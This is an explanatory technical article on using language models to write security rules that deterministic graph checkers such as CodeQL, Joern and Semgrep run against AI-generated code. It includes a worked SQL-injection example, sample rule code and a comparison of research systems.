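# Auditing AI-generated code with security rules written by a language model and run by a deterministic graph checker

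## What is proposed and how to judge it

Software teams have long used static analysis, which examines source code without running it, to look for security flaws. Many of the tools use rules that describe patterns that tend to be dangerous, and they report every place where those patterns occur. Specialists have mostly written these rules by hand, which is slow. More recently, researchers have had large language models write the rules, while a conventional program with no learned component still searches the code.

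The idea appeals to teams that receive more AI-written code than they can review. Apache DataFusion, an open-source query engine for databases, had about 300 pull requests (proposed code changes) open in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, Lamb (2026) describes one account that opened twelve in under three hours. Lamb attributes the backlog to changes now taking much less effort to produce than to review.

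Some organisations use AI to review AI-generated code, but this does not seem to clear the review queue. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of AI code review, in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, drew on 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses at one large software company and found no link between using AI review and having less difficulty keeping up. For security in particular, a team in this position wants a check it can repeat and read.

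### Three roles

The code generator is the model that writes the application. The rule writer is a model, possibly the same one, that writes a rule for a flaw from a description or some examples of it. The graph checker is a conventional program that turns the application's code into a graph of how statements and data connect, and raises an alert wherever the code matches the rule.

*The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in PaddleOCR, a Python text-recognition toolkit, that shows what a rule has to express. The program took a path the user had picked in a file dialog, derived a directory name from it and inserted the result into an operating-system command. A path containing certain characters could therefore cause another command to run. A rule for this flaw names a source, where untrusted data enters (the dialog), a sink, where the data can do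 harm (the function that runs commands), and the sanitizers, operations in between that make the data safe, such as quoting special characters. The checker then flags any route from source to sink without a sanitizer. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern behind thirteen recorded vulnerabilities in different Python projects, so one good rule can be used many times.

The names for such flaws come from two public catalogues. A CVE is a specific vulnerability in a specific product, and the CVE Program's *About CVE* describes a catalogue with one record for each publicly disclosed vulnerability. A CWE is a numbered type of weakness. For example, CWE-78 covers the injection of operating-system commands in any product. The CVE Program's *Terminology* connects the two by defining a vulnerability as an exploitable flaw that results from a weakness.

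The alternative is to give a model the code and ask for a verdict. *Finding Vulnerabilities via LLM-Augmented Semantics-Aware Type-Checking* (2026) compares the two designs and criticises both, because a model that has to judge a whole codebase may miss flaws, while nobody can write rules for everything and rigid logic captures some flaws badly. A team that asks for verdicts also relies on the model's judgement again with every change, whereas a team that asks for a rule relies on it once and can read, test and correct the rule before using it.

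### What determinism does and does not guarantee

The same version of a deterministic checker raises the same alerts whenever it applies the same rule to the same code. An experiment by Wu and colleagues gives an idea of how useful this is. Their system uses fixed matching to pick out suspicious places and then has a language model judge each one. They scanned an old version of Pillow, a Python imaging library, ten times with identical settings. The fixed stages produced the same 8,115 candidates every time. The model's verdicts produced between 125 and 147 findings per run, a little over half of the 243 different findings across all ten runs. Only 56 findings appeared in every run.

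However, 93% of the candidates received the same verdict in every run, and the verdicts varied only for borderline ones. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a vendor's study that used the vendor's own scanner as its reference, found a similar pattern. When models found a reference flaw, they found it in all five runs 85% of the time, but only 14% of their additional reports recurred in every run. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), by contrast, found that no model gave consistent results across three identical rounds, although Gemini came close.

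Determinism also makes alerts traceable. Each alert identifies a rule and a line of code, so anyone who doubts it can check both. A model's explanation of its own verdict is a weaker record. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) checked such explanations stage by stage and found errors about as often when the verdict was right as when it was wrong. The problem does not seem to be basic code reading. In *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a DeepSeek model reasoned through Python programs to predict their output, and none of its 337 claims about program structure was wrong, though the programs were short exercises rather than full applications.

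Conventional static analysis tools are not always deterministic either. *An Extensive Empirical Study of Nondeterministic Behavior in Static Analysis Tools* (Miao, Mordahl and colleagues, 2025) reports nondeterministic behaviour in 8 of 12 popular open-source analysers. Common causes were concurrency and code that relied on the order of unordered data. A team that needs repeatable results should run its checker more than once and compare the results.

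Repeatable results can still be wrong, because the checker applies a mistaken rule as consistently as a correct one. *Automated Static Vulnerability Detection via a Holistic Neuro-symbolic Approach* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that human experts wrote to detect prototype pollution, a JavaScript flaw in which an attacker alters an object from which other objects inherit. The experts spent three weeks developing the rule and another month refining it. It looked for code that fetches the shared object in one step and changes it in another, so it missed code that did both in a single expression. A rule written by a model can have the same sort of gap. The model can also write a different rule when asked again, so identical results are guaranteed only after the team freezes the rule's text.

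### Why silence is not evidence of safety

A scan may raise no alerts because it has no rule for the flaw. GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.1 (2026-07-15)* (2026) puts the default set for CodeQL, a widely used graph checker, at 497 security rules covering 170 CWEs. An extended set adds 131 rules and 32 CWEs. The full CWE list contains 956 weaknesses, according to the CWE Program's *News & Events* (2026). Comparing these totals somewhat understates CodeQL's coverage, because the full list includes hardware weaknesses that no scan of application code could find. But a CWE counts as covered if any rule addresses it, and the prototype-pollution case shows that a rule can still miss some instances of the weakness.

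The scan may also have failed to finish. GitHub's *Exit codes* lists separate codes for a run that found no code to analyse, a run that ran out of memory and a run in which at least one rule timed out. After a timeout, results from the rules that finished can still appear as usual, so someone who checks only the alerts could mistake a partial scan for a clean one.

Wu and colleagues' Pillow experiment shows how large the resulting losses can be. Of the 21 vulnerabilities later found in the old version, only five reached the model. The system never selected 14 of them as candidates, in eight cases because it had no rule for that CWE, and a fixed filter discarded two more. The system looks for particular function calls, which is cruder than searching a full graph, so a graph checker might have recovered some of the missed vulnerabilities, but not the eight for which no rule existed.

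### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a codebase contains 20 real flaws of one type. A rule raises 30 alerts, and 12 of them point to real flaws, each a different one. Precision is the share of alerts that are real flaws, here 12/30 = 0.40. Recall is the share of real flaws that the rule flags, here 12/20 = 0.60. F1 combines the two in a way that punishes a low value of either:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.40 × 0.60 / 1.00 = 0.48

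An F1 score does not show whether a rule's errors are mostly missed flaws or false alarms. A rule with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.33 scores about 0.48, but it would waste almost none of a reviewer's time and miss two flaws in three. *Finding Vulnerabilities via LLM-Augmented Semantics-Aware Type-Checking* cites a study in which model-written rules reached an F1 of 0.18, a poor score that could result from missed flaws, false alarms or both.

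Recall is harder to measure than precision because nobody knows how many flaws a real program contains, so researchers usually count against known CVEs. Wu and colleagues tested an old version of wolfSSL, an encryption library, against 64 CVEs that its developers disclosed later. The better of their two configurations found 33, a recall of 52% against that list. The two configurations reported 103 and 70 findings, most of which matched no disclosed CVE. Some of the unmatched findings could be real flaws that nobody has disclosed yet, so measuring precision requires someone to examine them one by one.

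It also matters whether a person or an AI wrote the code a rule was tested on. Researchers have tested model-written rules on software written by people. They have also run the ready-made rules that come with tools such as CodeQL or Semgrep on AI-generated code, which is insecure often enough to be worth checking. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of model-written rules on AI-generated code. The existing results are indirect evidence at best, because AI systems may favour different libraries and make different mistakes from the programmers whose flaws the rules describe.

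### The dispute over the approach

Supporters of separating proposal from execution point to the different strengths of each part. Li and colleagues credit models with recognising patterns and inferring meaning from names and comments, and conventional analysis with rigour and scale. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection* (2026) argues that strict logical verification should stay separate from text generation because hallucination is dangerous in security work. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) says static analysis takes few resources and can cover paths that no test exercises, but notes that its ruleset limits what it can find.

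The weak point is the handover from the model to the checker. The checker can establish that code matches a rule, but testing is needed to show whether the rule matches the flaw. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes a similar problem in a related design, in which a model writes a small stand-in program around a suspicious piece of code and a conventional analyser checks whether the error can occur in it. Even if the analyser rules the error out in the stand-in, it cannot establish that the stand-in preserves every execution that triggers the error in the original.

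OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) goes further and argues against starting from static analysis at all, because the hardest flaws are usually not about where data flows. Its example is a web application that checks a redirect address against a list of permitted patterns before decoding it. Decoding can change what the address means and so defeat the check, but a rule that treats the check as a sanitizer does not report the flaw. OpenAI's product has a model read the code and then, where possible, try to trigger the suspected flaw in an isolated environment. The company is defending its own design, but the example is fair. A rule could express that order of operations, but only if somebody had thought of it. OpenAI grants that static tools are good at catching known patterns at scale.

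Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, doubts that any method of checking code after it is written can be enough. The most important vulnerabilities are rare and appear only when a long chain of conditions is met. Large programs have far too many possible executions to explore, so a defender with a fixed budget can only sample them. Defenders often miss a flaw because they never reached it, and an attacker with a stronger model or more patience can search where they did not. Livshits directs this argument mainly at probabilistic checkers, meaning models that review or attack other models' code, but says that traditional static analysers face the same explosion of paths. A graph checker therefore avoids the randomness of a probabilistic checker but can still leave paths unexplored.

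Formal methods would give firmer guarantees, but in Livshits's view they fit badly with "vibe coding", a fast way of working in which developers describe what they want and accept what the model produces. One example is Astrogator, which compares generated code with a formal statement of the user's intent. In a test on 1,260 programs, it verified correct code in 83% of cases and identified incorrect code in 92%. A developer has to review the remaining cases, but developers who work this way habitually click "accept all changes".

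This second objection seems weaker for security rules. Astrogator needs a new statement of intent for each task, whereas a specialist can review a rule once and apply it to every later change. However, somebody still has to judge the alerts, and a developer in a hurry may dismiss them without checking.

Livshits would rather prevent the flaws by placing hard limits on the code a model can write, such as requiring a bounds check before each array access. The paper argues for this approach but does not test it. Somebody would also have to write the limits, which would miss unforeseen flaws just as easily as a set of rules does.

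## Building the graph and running a rule on it

A small Python application is enough to show how a graph checker builds its graph and applies a rule to it. The application uses Flask, a framework for building websites. A customer requests an invoice by its number, a helper function inserts the number into a query in SQL, a language for querying databases, and the application runs the query:

```python
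1  def build_sql(value):
2      return "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = '" + value + "'"
3
4  @app.get("/invoice")
5  def show_invoice():
6      number = request.args.get("number")
7      sql = build_sql(number)
8      cursor.execute(sql)
9      return render(cursor.fetchall())
```

A customer who sends 1042 gets invoice 1042. An attacker can instead send `x' OR '1'='1`. The first quotation mark ends the invoice number early and the rest adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every invoice. This is SQL injection, or CWE-89. The repaired version no longer needs the helper, because it keeps the number out of the query text:

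```python
6      number = request.args.get("number")
7      sql = "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = %s"
8      cursor.execute(sql, (number,))
```

The `%s` is a placeholder for the number, which the application passes separately as a bound parameter. The database library treats the number as data, whatever characters it contains. Neither version checks that the invoice belongs to the customer who requested it, which is a different flaw.

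### Syntax, order and dependence

A plain text search could find every call to `execute`, but it could not reliably tell the two versions apart. Yamaguchi, Golde and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling and Discovering Vulnerabilities with Code Property Graphs*, illustrate the problem with libssh2, a library for encrypted remote connections. A security researcher had found a flaw in it by using a text pattern to search for arithmetic inside memory-allocation calls. The code added 1 to a length that came from the network. If an attacker sent the largest 32-bit length, the sum wrapped round to zero, and the code copied a long message into a tiny piece of memory. The pattern matched the addition but could not express that an attacker controlled the length, that nothing had checked it beforehand, or that the variable was 32 bits wide.

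Yamaguchi and colleagues expressed such conditions by combining three representations that compilers and program-analysis tools already used.

The abstract syntax tree records how expressions nest. In the invoice application, line 8 becomes a node for the call, with `cursor` and `sql` below it. Line 2 becomes a return node with an addition below it. One side of that addition is the closing quotation mark, and the other is another addition that joins the start of the query to `value`. The tree contains every detail of the code, but it has no edges that show the order in which statements run or where a value came from.

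The control-flow graph records the order in which code can run. Its nodes are statements and conditions, and its edges lead to whatever can run next. In `show_invoice`, the edges go from line 6 to line 7, then to 8 and 9. If a developer put lines 7 to 9 inside `if number.isdigit():`, which tests whether the number contains only digits, the condition would have one edge for true and one for false, and only the true edge would lead to the query. The checker builds this graph from the syntax tree by laying out the ordinary branches and loops, then correcting the result for jumps such as `break`.

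The program dependence graph shows which statements influence which others. A data-dependence edge leads from a statement that sets a variable to a statement that uses that value, so one edge runs from line 6 to line 7 for `number` and another from line 7 to line 8 for `sql`. To find these edges, the checker lists the variables that each statement sets and uses, then works out which assignments can still be in force when a statement runs. If a new line between 6 and 7 set `number` to a constant, the edge from line 6 would disappear. A control-dependence edge leads from a condition to a statement whose execution depends on it. With the `isdigit` test in place, the test would have edges to lines 7, 8 and 9. The dependence graph alone does not preserve the order of statements, so it cannot show whether a check comes before or after the operation it should protect.

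### The code property graph

Each statement and each condition has a node in all three representations. Yamaguchi and colleagues used these shared nodes to join the representations into one code property graph. Formally, it is a graph G = (V, E, λ, μ) in which

V = V_AST

E = E_AST ∪ E_CFG ∪ E_PDG

The nodes V are those of the syntax tree, which already include every statement and condition. The edges E combine those of the syntax tree, the control-flow graph and the program dependence graph. The function λ gives each edge a label, such as "data dependence", and μ attaches properties to nodes and edges, such as a variable's name. Two nodes can have several edges between them. For example, lines 7 and 8 have both a control-flow edge and a data-dependence edge.

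A rule is a series of traversals through this graph. A traversal is a function that takes a set of nodes and returns another set. One traversal might return all calls to `execute`, the next might return the first arguments of those calls, and a third might return the statements that set the variables in those arguments. Because the graph has all three kinds of edge, a single rule can check the structure of an expression, where its data comes from, and the order in which statements run.

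The specification for the current form of the graph, by Yamaguchi, Lottmann and colleagues, in *Code Property Graph Specification 1.1*, also connects each call to the function that it invokes. Slightly simplified, these are the edges that matter for the flawed invoice code:

| From | Edge | To |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment to `number`, line 6 | Data dependence (`number`) | Call to `build_sql`, line 7 |
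| Call to `build_sql`, line 7 | Argument 1 | `number` |
| Call to `build_sql`, line 7 | Call | Function `build_sql`, line 1 |
| Parameter `value`, line 1 | Data dependence (`value`) | Return statement, line 2 |
| Assignment to `sql`, line 7 | Data dependence (`sql`) | Call to `execute`, line 8 |
| Call to `execute`, line 8 | Argument 0 (the object it acts on) | `cursor` |
| Call to `execute`, line 8 | Argument 1 | `sql` |

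In the repaired version, argument 1 of `execute` is still `sql`, but `sql` now holds a fixed string. The number reaches `execute` through argument 2.

Yamaguchi and colleagues tried the graph on the Linux kernel. They first sorted the kernel's 88 vulnerabilities from 2012 into 12 types and worked out which types a rule could describe. With the syntax tree alone, rules could describe only some insecure function arguments. With all three representations, they could describe every type except race conditions, which depend on timing while the program runs, and design errors, which nobody can recognise without knowing what the designers intended. This part of the study measured what rules can express, which is easier than finding flaws because the researchers had already read the repairs.

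They then wrote four rules and ran them on a 2013 version of the kernel. The rules found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities. Developers had fixed 17 of them by publication and were fixing the other. Seven were buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of a piece of memory. The rule for these flagged 11 functions, so its precision, counted by function, was 7/11, or 0.64, but its recall is unknown. To limit false alarms, the rule accepted almost any comparison involving a length as a proper check, and the researchers acknowledge that some of those checks may be wrong. A rule that used only syntax found five of the 18 vulnerabilities, so a simple pattern is sometimes enough.

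The kernel's graph had 52 million nodes and 87 million edges. Building it took 110 minutes on a laptop with 8 GB of memory and used 28 GB of disk space, half of it for an index. The rules ran in under 40 seconds, so a team can build the graph once for each version of its code and try many rules on it.

Researchers had built a combined graph for C programs in 1994, and others had treated program analysis as a search for paths in a graph. Yamaguchi and colleagues' contribution was to use the combined graph to describe vulnerabilities. Their prototype grew into Joern, an open-source tool. According to Joern's *Code Property Graph*, research from 2014 to 2016 extended the approach to data that passes between functions and to languages such as PHP. From 2017 the security company ShiftLeft, now Qwiet AI, built commercial products on the graph, and later released its implementation and specification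 as open source. Joern's developers replaced the general-purpose graph databases of the early versions with one of their own.

### A rule for the invoice flaw

Like the rule for PaddleOCR, the invoice rule looks for a route from source to sink without a sanitizer. Specialists call this taint analysis and the untrusted data "tainted". For a match, Yamaguchi and colleagues require a chain of data-dependence edges from the source to the sink. Each edge in the chain must also have at least one control-flow path on which no statement overwrites the variable or matches the description of a sanitizer.

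Under the second condition, the order of statements matters. A check that comes after the query is not on the path, so it does not suppress the alert. However, the definition accepts any statement that looks like a sanitizer, even if the program ignores its result. This is the same weakness as in OpenAI's redirect example, where a real check came too early to be effective.

In readable form, the rule for the invoice application is:

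```
SOURCE:     any value read from the web request
SINK:       argument 1 of any call to cursor.execute
SANITIZER:  conversion to an integer

ALERT if data can pass from a SOURCE to a SINK
      without going through a SANITIZER
```

Converting input to an integer works as a sanitizer because an integer cannot contain a quotation mark. Python's `int` function raises an error if it receives the attacker's text, so the query never runs.

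CodeQL's query language expresses the same source and sink in a few lines, using the structure in GitHub's *Analyzing data flow in Python*:

```ql
import python
import semmle.python.dataflow.new.DataFlow
import semmle.python.dataflow.new.TaintTracking
import semmle.python.dataflow.new.RemoteFlowSources
import semmle.python.Concepts

module InvoiceConfig implements DataFlow::ConfigSig {
  predicate isSource(DataFlow::Node n) { n instanceof RemoteFlowSource }
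  predicate isSink(DataFlow::Node n) { n = any(SqlExecution e).getSql() }
}

module InvoiceFlow = TaintTracking::Global<InvoiceConfig>;

from DataFlow::Node origin, DataFlow::Node sqlText
where InvoiceFlow::flow(origin, sqlText)
select sqlText, "This SQL text contains data from $@.", origin, "the request"
```

`RemoteFlowSource` covers data that arrives over the network, and `SqlExecution` covers operations that run SQL. Another predicate, `isBarrier`, can specify sanitizers, but neither version of the application has any. `Global` makes the analysis follow data through the whole program. CodeQL also offers a local analysis, which is faster and more precise but ignores flow between functions, so it would stop tracking the invoice number at the call to `build_sql`.

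The rule works only if someone has described the relevant libraries to CodeQL. If a company has written its own function for running SQL, the rule's author has to add it to the category, as GitHub's *Class SqlExecution* explains. CodeQL already comes with a rule for SQL injection, but the example is useful because a rule for a less familiar flaw has the same parts.

### Running the rule on both versions

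On the flawed version, the analysis goes through these steps:

1. The checker finds a source on line 6, where the application reads the number from the request, and marks `number` as tainted.
2. A data-dependence edge leads to line 7, where `number` is the argument of `build_sql`.
3. The call edge leads into the helper, where the same data has the name `value`.
4. Line 2 joins `value` to the rest of the query. The result is a new string, but it still contains the attacker's text, so the taint continues.
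5. The helper returns the string to line 7, and `sql` becomes tainted.
6. A data-dependence edge leads to line 8, where `sql` is argument 1 of `execute`. The checker has reached a sink without passing a sanitizer, so it raises an alert.

Taint analysis differs from ordinary data-flow analysis in step 4. GitHub's *About data flow analysis* gives the example `y = x + 1`. Ordinary analysis follows only unchanged values, so it stops at `x`, while taint analysis continues to `y` because whoever controls `x` also influences `y`.

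On the repaired version, the checker again marks `number` as tainted on line 6. The taint passes to line 8, but only into argument 2, the bound parameter. Argument 1 is a fixed string from line 7, and no edge connects it to the request, so the checker raises no alert.

This result depends on the sink being argument 1. Suppose the rule named the whole call to `execute` as the sink. Tainted data enters that call in both versions, so the checker would flag the repaired code as well, and a developer who had done exactly the right thing would still get an alert. The mistake is easy to make. Joern's *Data-Flow Steps* demonstrates a search in which the sink is every argument of a text-comparison function, and someone who adapted that example to `execute` without narrowing it would get this false alarm. Semgrep's *Advanced taint analysis techniques* warns that a sink written as `sink(...)` matches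 taint in any argument. In Semgrep, which describes code by patterns, the correct version singles out the query text:

```yaml
pattern-sinks:
  - patterns:
      - pattern: $CURSOR.execute($SQL, ...)
      - focus-metavariable: $SQL
```

Names that begin with a dollar sign stand for any expression, and the last line restricts the sink to the first expression in the brackets. CodeQL's `getSql()` does the same in the earlier query.

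A query can bind one value and still insert another, such as a column name the user chose for sorting, directly into its text. A rule that watches argument 1 would flag this, but a rule that treats the whole call as the sink and a bound parameter as a sanitizer would miss it.

Even the careful rule misses some vulnerable code similar to the example. GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources*, the help page for CodeQL's ready-made rule, describes a case where the programmer binds the value properly but puts quotation marks around the placeholder. Most database libraries add their own quotation marks, so the extra pair makes the code vulnerable again. The invoice rule would raise no alert because the query text is a fixed string.

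Some sanitizers return a clean value, as `int` does. Others only check a value and stop the request if it is unsafe. Suppose the application called `require_digits(number)` before building the query. By default, a Semgrep sanitizer cleans only the occurrence of `number` inside that call, so using `number` in the query would still trigger an alert. The rule's author has to set the `by-side-effect` option for Semgrep to treat `number` as clean after the call.

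### Functions the checker cannot analyse

The checker can follow data through `build_sql` because the helper's code is part of the application. Most programs also call library functions whose code is not in the graph. A library model describes how data passes through such a function. Without one, the checker relies on an assumption that can determine whether it raises an alert.

Joern makes a cautious one. Joern's *Custom Data-Flow Semantics* explains that if any argument of an external function without a model is tainted, the taint spreads to all the other arguments and to the result. This avoids losing a real flow but can invent false ones. Suppose a developer adds a line to the repaired version that records each query before running it:

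```python
audit(sql, number)
```

If `audit` comes from an external package and has no model, the taint in `number` spreads to `sql`. Argument 1 of `execute` then appears tainted, and the checker flags safe code. A model for this function in Joern's notation would be `"audit" 1->1 2->2`, with the function's full name in place of `audit`. Under this model, each argument keeps its own taint and passes none to the other. Joern treats any flow missing from the model as absent, so an incomplete model can hide a real flaw.

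By default, Semgrep makes the narrower assumption that taint passes from an unknown function's arguments to its result, but not to its other arguments, so the `audit` line would cause no problem. The free Community Edition analyses one function at a time, so it treats every called function as unknown, including `build_sql`. It would still find the invoice flaw, because it assumes that taint entering the helper reaches the result. But it would raise the same alert if the helper made the code safe by first converting the number to an integer. It would miss the flaw if the helper ran the query itself, because it cannot connect a source and a sink in different functions.

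Semgrep's `taint_assume_safe_functions` option reverses the assumption, so unknown functions pass on no taint. This removes many false alarms, but the Community Edition would then miss the invoice flaw unless the rule named `build_sql` as a function that passes taint on.

Some functions also store data instead of returning it. In one of Semgrep's examples, a program adds user input to a set and later takes an item out and uses it. Semgrep misses this flow until the rule marks the whole set as tainted when a tainted item is added.

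### Joern, CodeQL and Semgrep

| | Joern | CodeQL | Semgrep Community Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tool builds | A code property graph | A relational database of the code | A syntax tree and a simplified form of the program for data flow |
| What a rule looks like | A series of steps through the graph | A database-style query in the language QL | A code pattern with placeholders |
| How far it follows data | Across functions and files | Within a function or across the program, depending on the rule | Within one function |

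Joern is a graph checker in the strict sense, since its rules directly follow the edges of a stored graph. CodeQL stores code in tables, one for each kind of language construct. But GitHub's *About CodeQL* explains that the database represents the syntax tree, the control-flow graph and the data-flow graph, and that rules can use all three. CodeQL is therefore also a graph checker for auditing code, although its graph is not a code property graph as Yamaguchi and colleagues defined it.

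Semgrep is a borderline case. Most of its rules match patterns in syntax, and its taint analysis gives rule authors no general graph to search. Semgrep's *Dataflow analysis engine overview* describes the engine's compromises. The engine considers paths that could never occur, and it may miss cases in which two names refer to the same data. It ignores language features it does not support, so a scan can finish normally with part of the code unexamined. Semgrep's commercial version follows data between functions, by default within a single file, which brings it closer to Joern and CodeQL.

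Semgrep's simpler design lets it run with little processor time and memory. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) measured it on C and C++ code spanning about a decade and found that a typical scan used around 5 seconds of processor time and 180 MiB of memory. The median elapsed time was about 30 seconds for code from 2024 and 2025, and the slowest 1% of scans took more than ten minutes. Following data across files takes longer. Semgrep (2026) reports that redesigning its commercial engine cut the 95th-percentile scan time from 10 minutes to 7 minutes 30 seconds.

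CodeQL takes longer to start. In *Evaluating Cryptographic API Misuse Detectors for Go* (2026), CodeQL took a median of 144 seconds per project to create its database and another 70 seconds to run its rules. Snyk Code, the fastest tool in that comparison, took 16 seconds in total. These figures come from different projects and a different language than the Semgrep measurements, so they give only a rough idea of how much slower CodeQL is than Semgrep. CodeQL can run many rules on the same database, so each additional rule adds much less time than the first. But a database describes the code at one moment, so a team that checks every proposed change has to create a new one each time.

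Joern divides its time between building and searching the graph in a similar way, as the kernel experiment showed, although that experiment ran a prototype on a 2014 laptop and its timings are a poor guide to the current version's speed. Joern works out which function each call refers to while it builds the graph, so building takes longer and searches are faster. For languages such as Python, it may also have to infer what type of object a variable holds, which takes a lot of computation. If it cannot identify the function behind a call, a rule may have to match the call by its short name. In the invoice application, the rule would then flag tainted data passed to any function named `execute`, even one unrelated to databases.

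For a team that wants a model to write its rules, how well the model can write in a tool's rule language may matter more than the tool's speed. In *Neuro-symbolic Static Analysis with LLM-generated Vulnerability Patterns* (2025), a model produced working rules in Joern's language for 77.5% of 182 example vulnerabilities, but in CodeQL's richer and more complex language for only 53.3%.

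## Getting a model to write the rule

A team using a model first has to decide how much to let it write. The model can name risky functions for an existing rule, write a whole rule, or write a program that extends the checker. It can also write nothing and operate the checker through fixed tools. The choice affects what a reviewer can read afterwards and whether the team needs the model again for each scan.

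### How much the model writes

IRIS, a 2024 system for Java programs, gives the model the smallest job. The model identifies sources and sinks, and CodeQL's existing rules do the rest. For the invoice application, the model would specify that `request.args.get` returns untrusted data and `cursor.execute` runs SQL. A reviewer can check such entries against a library's documentation without knowing CodeQL. However, the lists can become very long. In *QLCoder*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran IRIS on 24 recent vulnerabilities, and nine of the resulting rules ran out of memory because they contained so many sources and sinks.

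IRIS can only look for types of flaw that CodeQL's rules already cover. Its model also does not identify sanitizers, the functions that clean input, so CodeQL may still raise alerts on data that has passed through a company's own sanitizer. According to Li and colleagues, IRIS also uses a model to discard alerts that look false, so its final results depend partly on a model's output.

Other systems, such as MoCQ (Li and colleagues), QLCoder (Wang and colleagues) and DNA (*DNA*, 2026), have the model write the whole rule, including the sanitizers and the logic that connects source to sink. These systems can address flaws for which nobody has written a rule. A reviewer has to know the rule language, but the rule is usually a few pages at most and contains every decision the model made.

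One of QLCoder's published rules looks for path traversal, in which an attacker uses a file path to escape the intended folder. The rule accepts several general safeguards, such as rejecting any path that contains `..`, but it also treats a path as safe after a call to any function named `validateArchiveEntry`. That name makes sense in the project the rule came from, but a function with the same name in another project might check something else. A careful reviewer would therefore remove this exception before using the rule more widely.

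KNighter, from 2025, gives the model more freedom. Starting from a fix to the Linux kernel, it has a model write a plug-in for the Clang Static Analyzer, a tool that simulates the possible paths through C and C++ programs. KNighter corrects compilation errors in the plug-in and runs it on the code before and after the fix. Wang and colleagues point out that models have seen far more C than CodeQL in training, which makes plug-ins easier to write. But plug-ins are harder to review because they can contain their own logic for tracking values, so a reviewer has to check how a plug-in analyses the program as well as what it looks for.

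*TyPatch* (2026) describes a way to check code without having the model write that logic. The model turns a repair into a typestate rule, which lists the states an object can be in, such as locked and unlocked, and the operations that are wrong in each state. An engine shared by all the rules then follows the object through the program, so a mistake by the model affects only the rule that contains it. CodeQL and Joern limit the effect of mistakes in the same way.

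*Bridging Code Property Graphs and Language Models for Program Analysis* (Lekssays, 2026) avoids model-written rules because models often invent functions that Joern's query language lacks. Its system, codebadger, gives the model ready-made operations for finding sources and sinks, tracing data between them, or extracting a slice, which contains only the statements that influence a chosen line. The model chooses the next operation, and codebadger translates the request into a Joern query that people wrote in advance.

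In one case study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used these tools on an old version of libtiff, an image library. It traced a caller-controlled offset to a memory address calculation and found that the program checked the bounds too late. It then wrote a program that triggered the resulting buffer overflow. The log of its requests shows what it examined, and repeating any operation would return the same result. But the model drew the conclusion itself, and the work produced no rule that a team could run on the next version.

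The ready-made operations did not cover everything. In two of the three case studies, the model also wrote its own Joern queries, and Lekssays reports that it sometimes got them wrong. Three case studies are too few to show how often the approach works. LLMxCPG, a 2025 system that Lekssays developed with others, divides the work in a similar way. It uses the code property graph to reduce the amount of code by up to 90%, then has a model judge what is left.

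### Letting the model judge during the scan

*Finding Vulnerabilities via LLM-Augmented Semantics-Aware Type-Checking* (August 2026) proposes a design that deliberately gives up some determinism. A conventional program follows the control-flow graph of a Python web application from each point where requests arrive. At each assignment, call or branch, it prompts the model Qwen3 32B to describe in words what the data now means. It might describe one variable as "a path provided by an external client pointing to a pdf file". When the application passes data to an outside library function, the model goes through a checklist for each type of flaw. For path traversal, it checks whether the function accesses a path, whether a client supplied part of that path, and whether the function itself makes the path safe.

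The advantage is that nobody has to describe every library beforehand. In one application, a user could choose the file path passed to `pymupdf4llm.to_markdown`, which opens a PDF and converts it to text. CodeQL and Bandit, a rule-based tool for Python, both missed the flaw because neither had a record that this function reads files. The model recognised that it does from the function's name and context.

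The disadvantage is that the model's judgements can vary, even with a fixed traversal order and settings that reduce randomness. One application contained five similar SQL injections, and the system found four. It missed the fifth because the model classified `db.query` as not executing SQL there, although it had classified it as executing SQL in the other four places. A reviewer can read the model's descriptions, but correcting one does not prevent the same mistake at the next call.

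Each scan also needs the model again. On 103 popular open-source projects, the system averaged about 1,700 model requests, 54 minutes and an estimated $0.23 per project. On a set of smaller programs, it took about 25 minutes per program, while CodeQL took 15 seconds. For a team that checks every proposed change, the delay would be a bigger problem than the price.

The two approaches could be combined. Once a language model identifies that `to_markdown` reads a file, it could record this as a library model for a graph checker. A person could then review the entry once, and later scans would apply it consistently.

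| Design | What the model produces | What a reviewer can check | Is the model needed to raise alerts in a new scan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | Lists of sources and sinks | Each entry | Only to list the functions of a new project |
| MoCQ, QLCoder, DNA | A whole rule | The text of the rule | No |
| KNighter | A plug-in | The plug-in's code, including its analysis logic | No |
| TyPatch | A rule about an object's states | The text of the rule | No |
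| codebadger | Requests to fixed tools and a conclusion | The log of requests | Yes |
| Type-checking design | Descriptions of data and verdicts | Each description and verdict | Yes |

A whole rule seems the best compromise for a team that wants a check it can read and repeat, since such a rule can also cover new types of flaw. But whole rules are difficult for models to write.

### Why first attempts fail

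Before building MoCQ, Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write rules without help for five types of vulnerability, giving it a vulnerable example each time. They tried a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request with two sample rules, and repeated each combination ten times. Only one of 300 attempts produced a rule that found the example in the prompt, a JavaScript command injection.

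The published breakdown covers 210 of these attempts. In 194 the rule did not run, in 15 it ran but missed the example, and in one it worked. All 16 rules that ran came from the prompts with sample rules. The samples clearly helped the model write rules that ran, but hardly helped it write rules that caught the example.

One rule for prototype pollution had both a syntax error and a runtime error, which Li and colleagues do not count separately. A Joern query has to begin with `cpg`, the name of the graph, but the model began with `code.call`, which is a syntax error. After the researchers corrected this, the rule failed while running because it searched for an operation named `assignment`, which Joern stores as `<operator>.assignment`. Two of the researchers tried to repair the broken rules by hand and often needed several hours just to fix one rule's syntax and structure.

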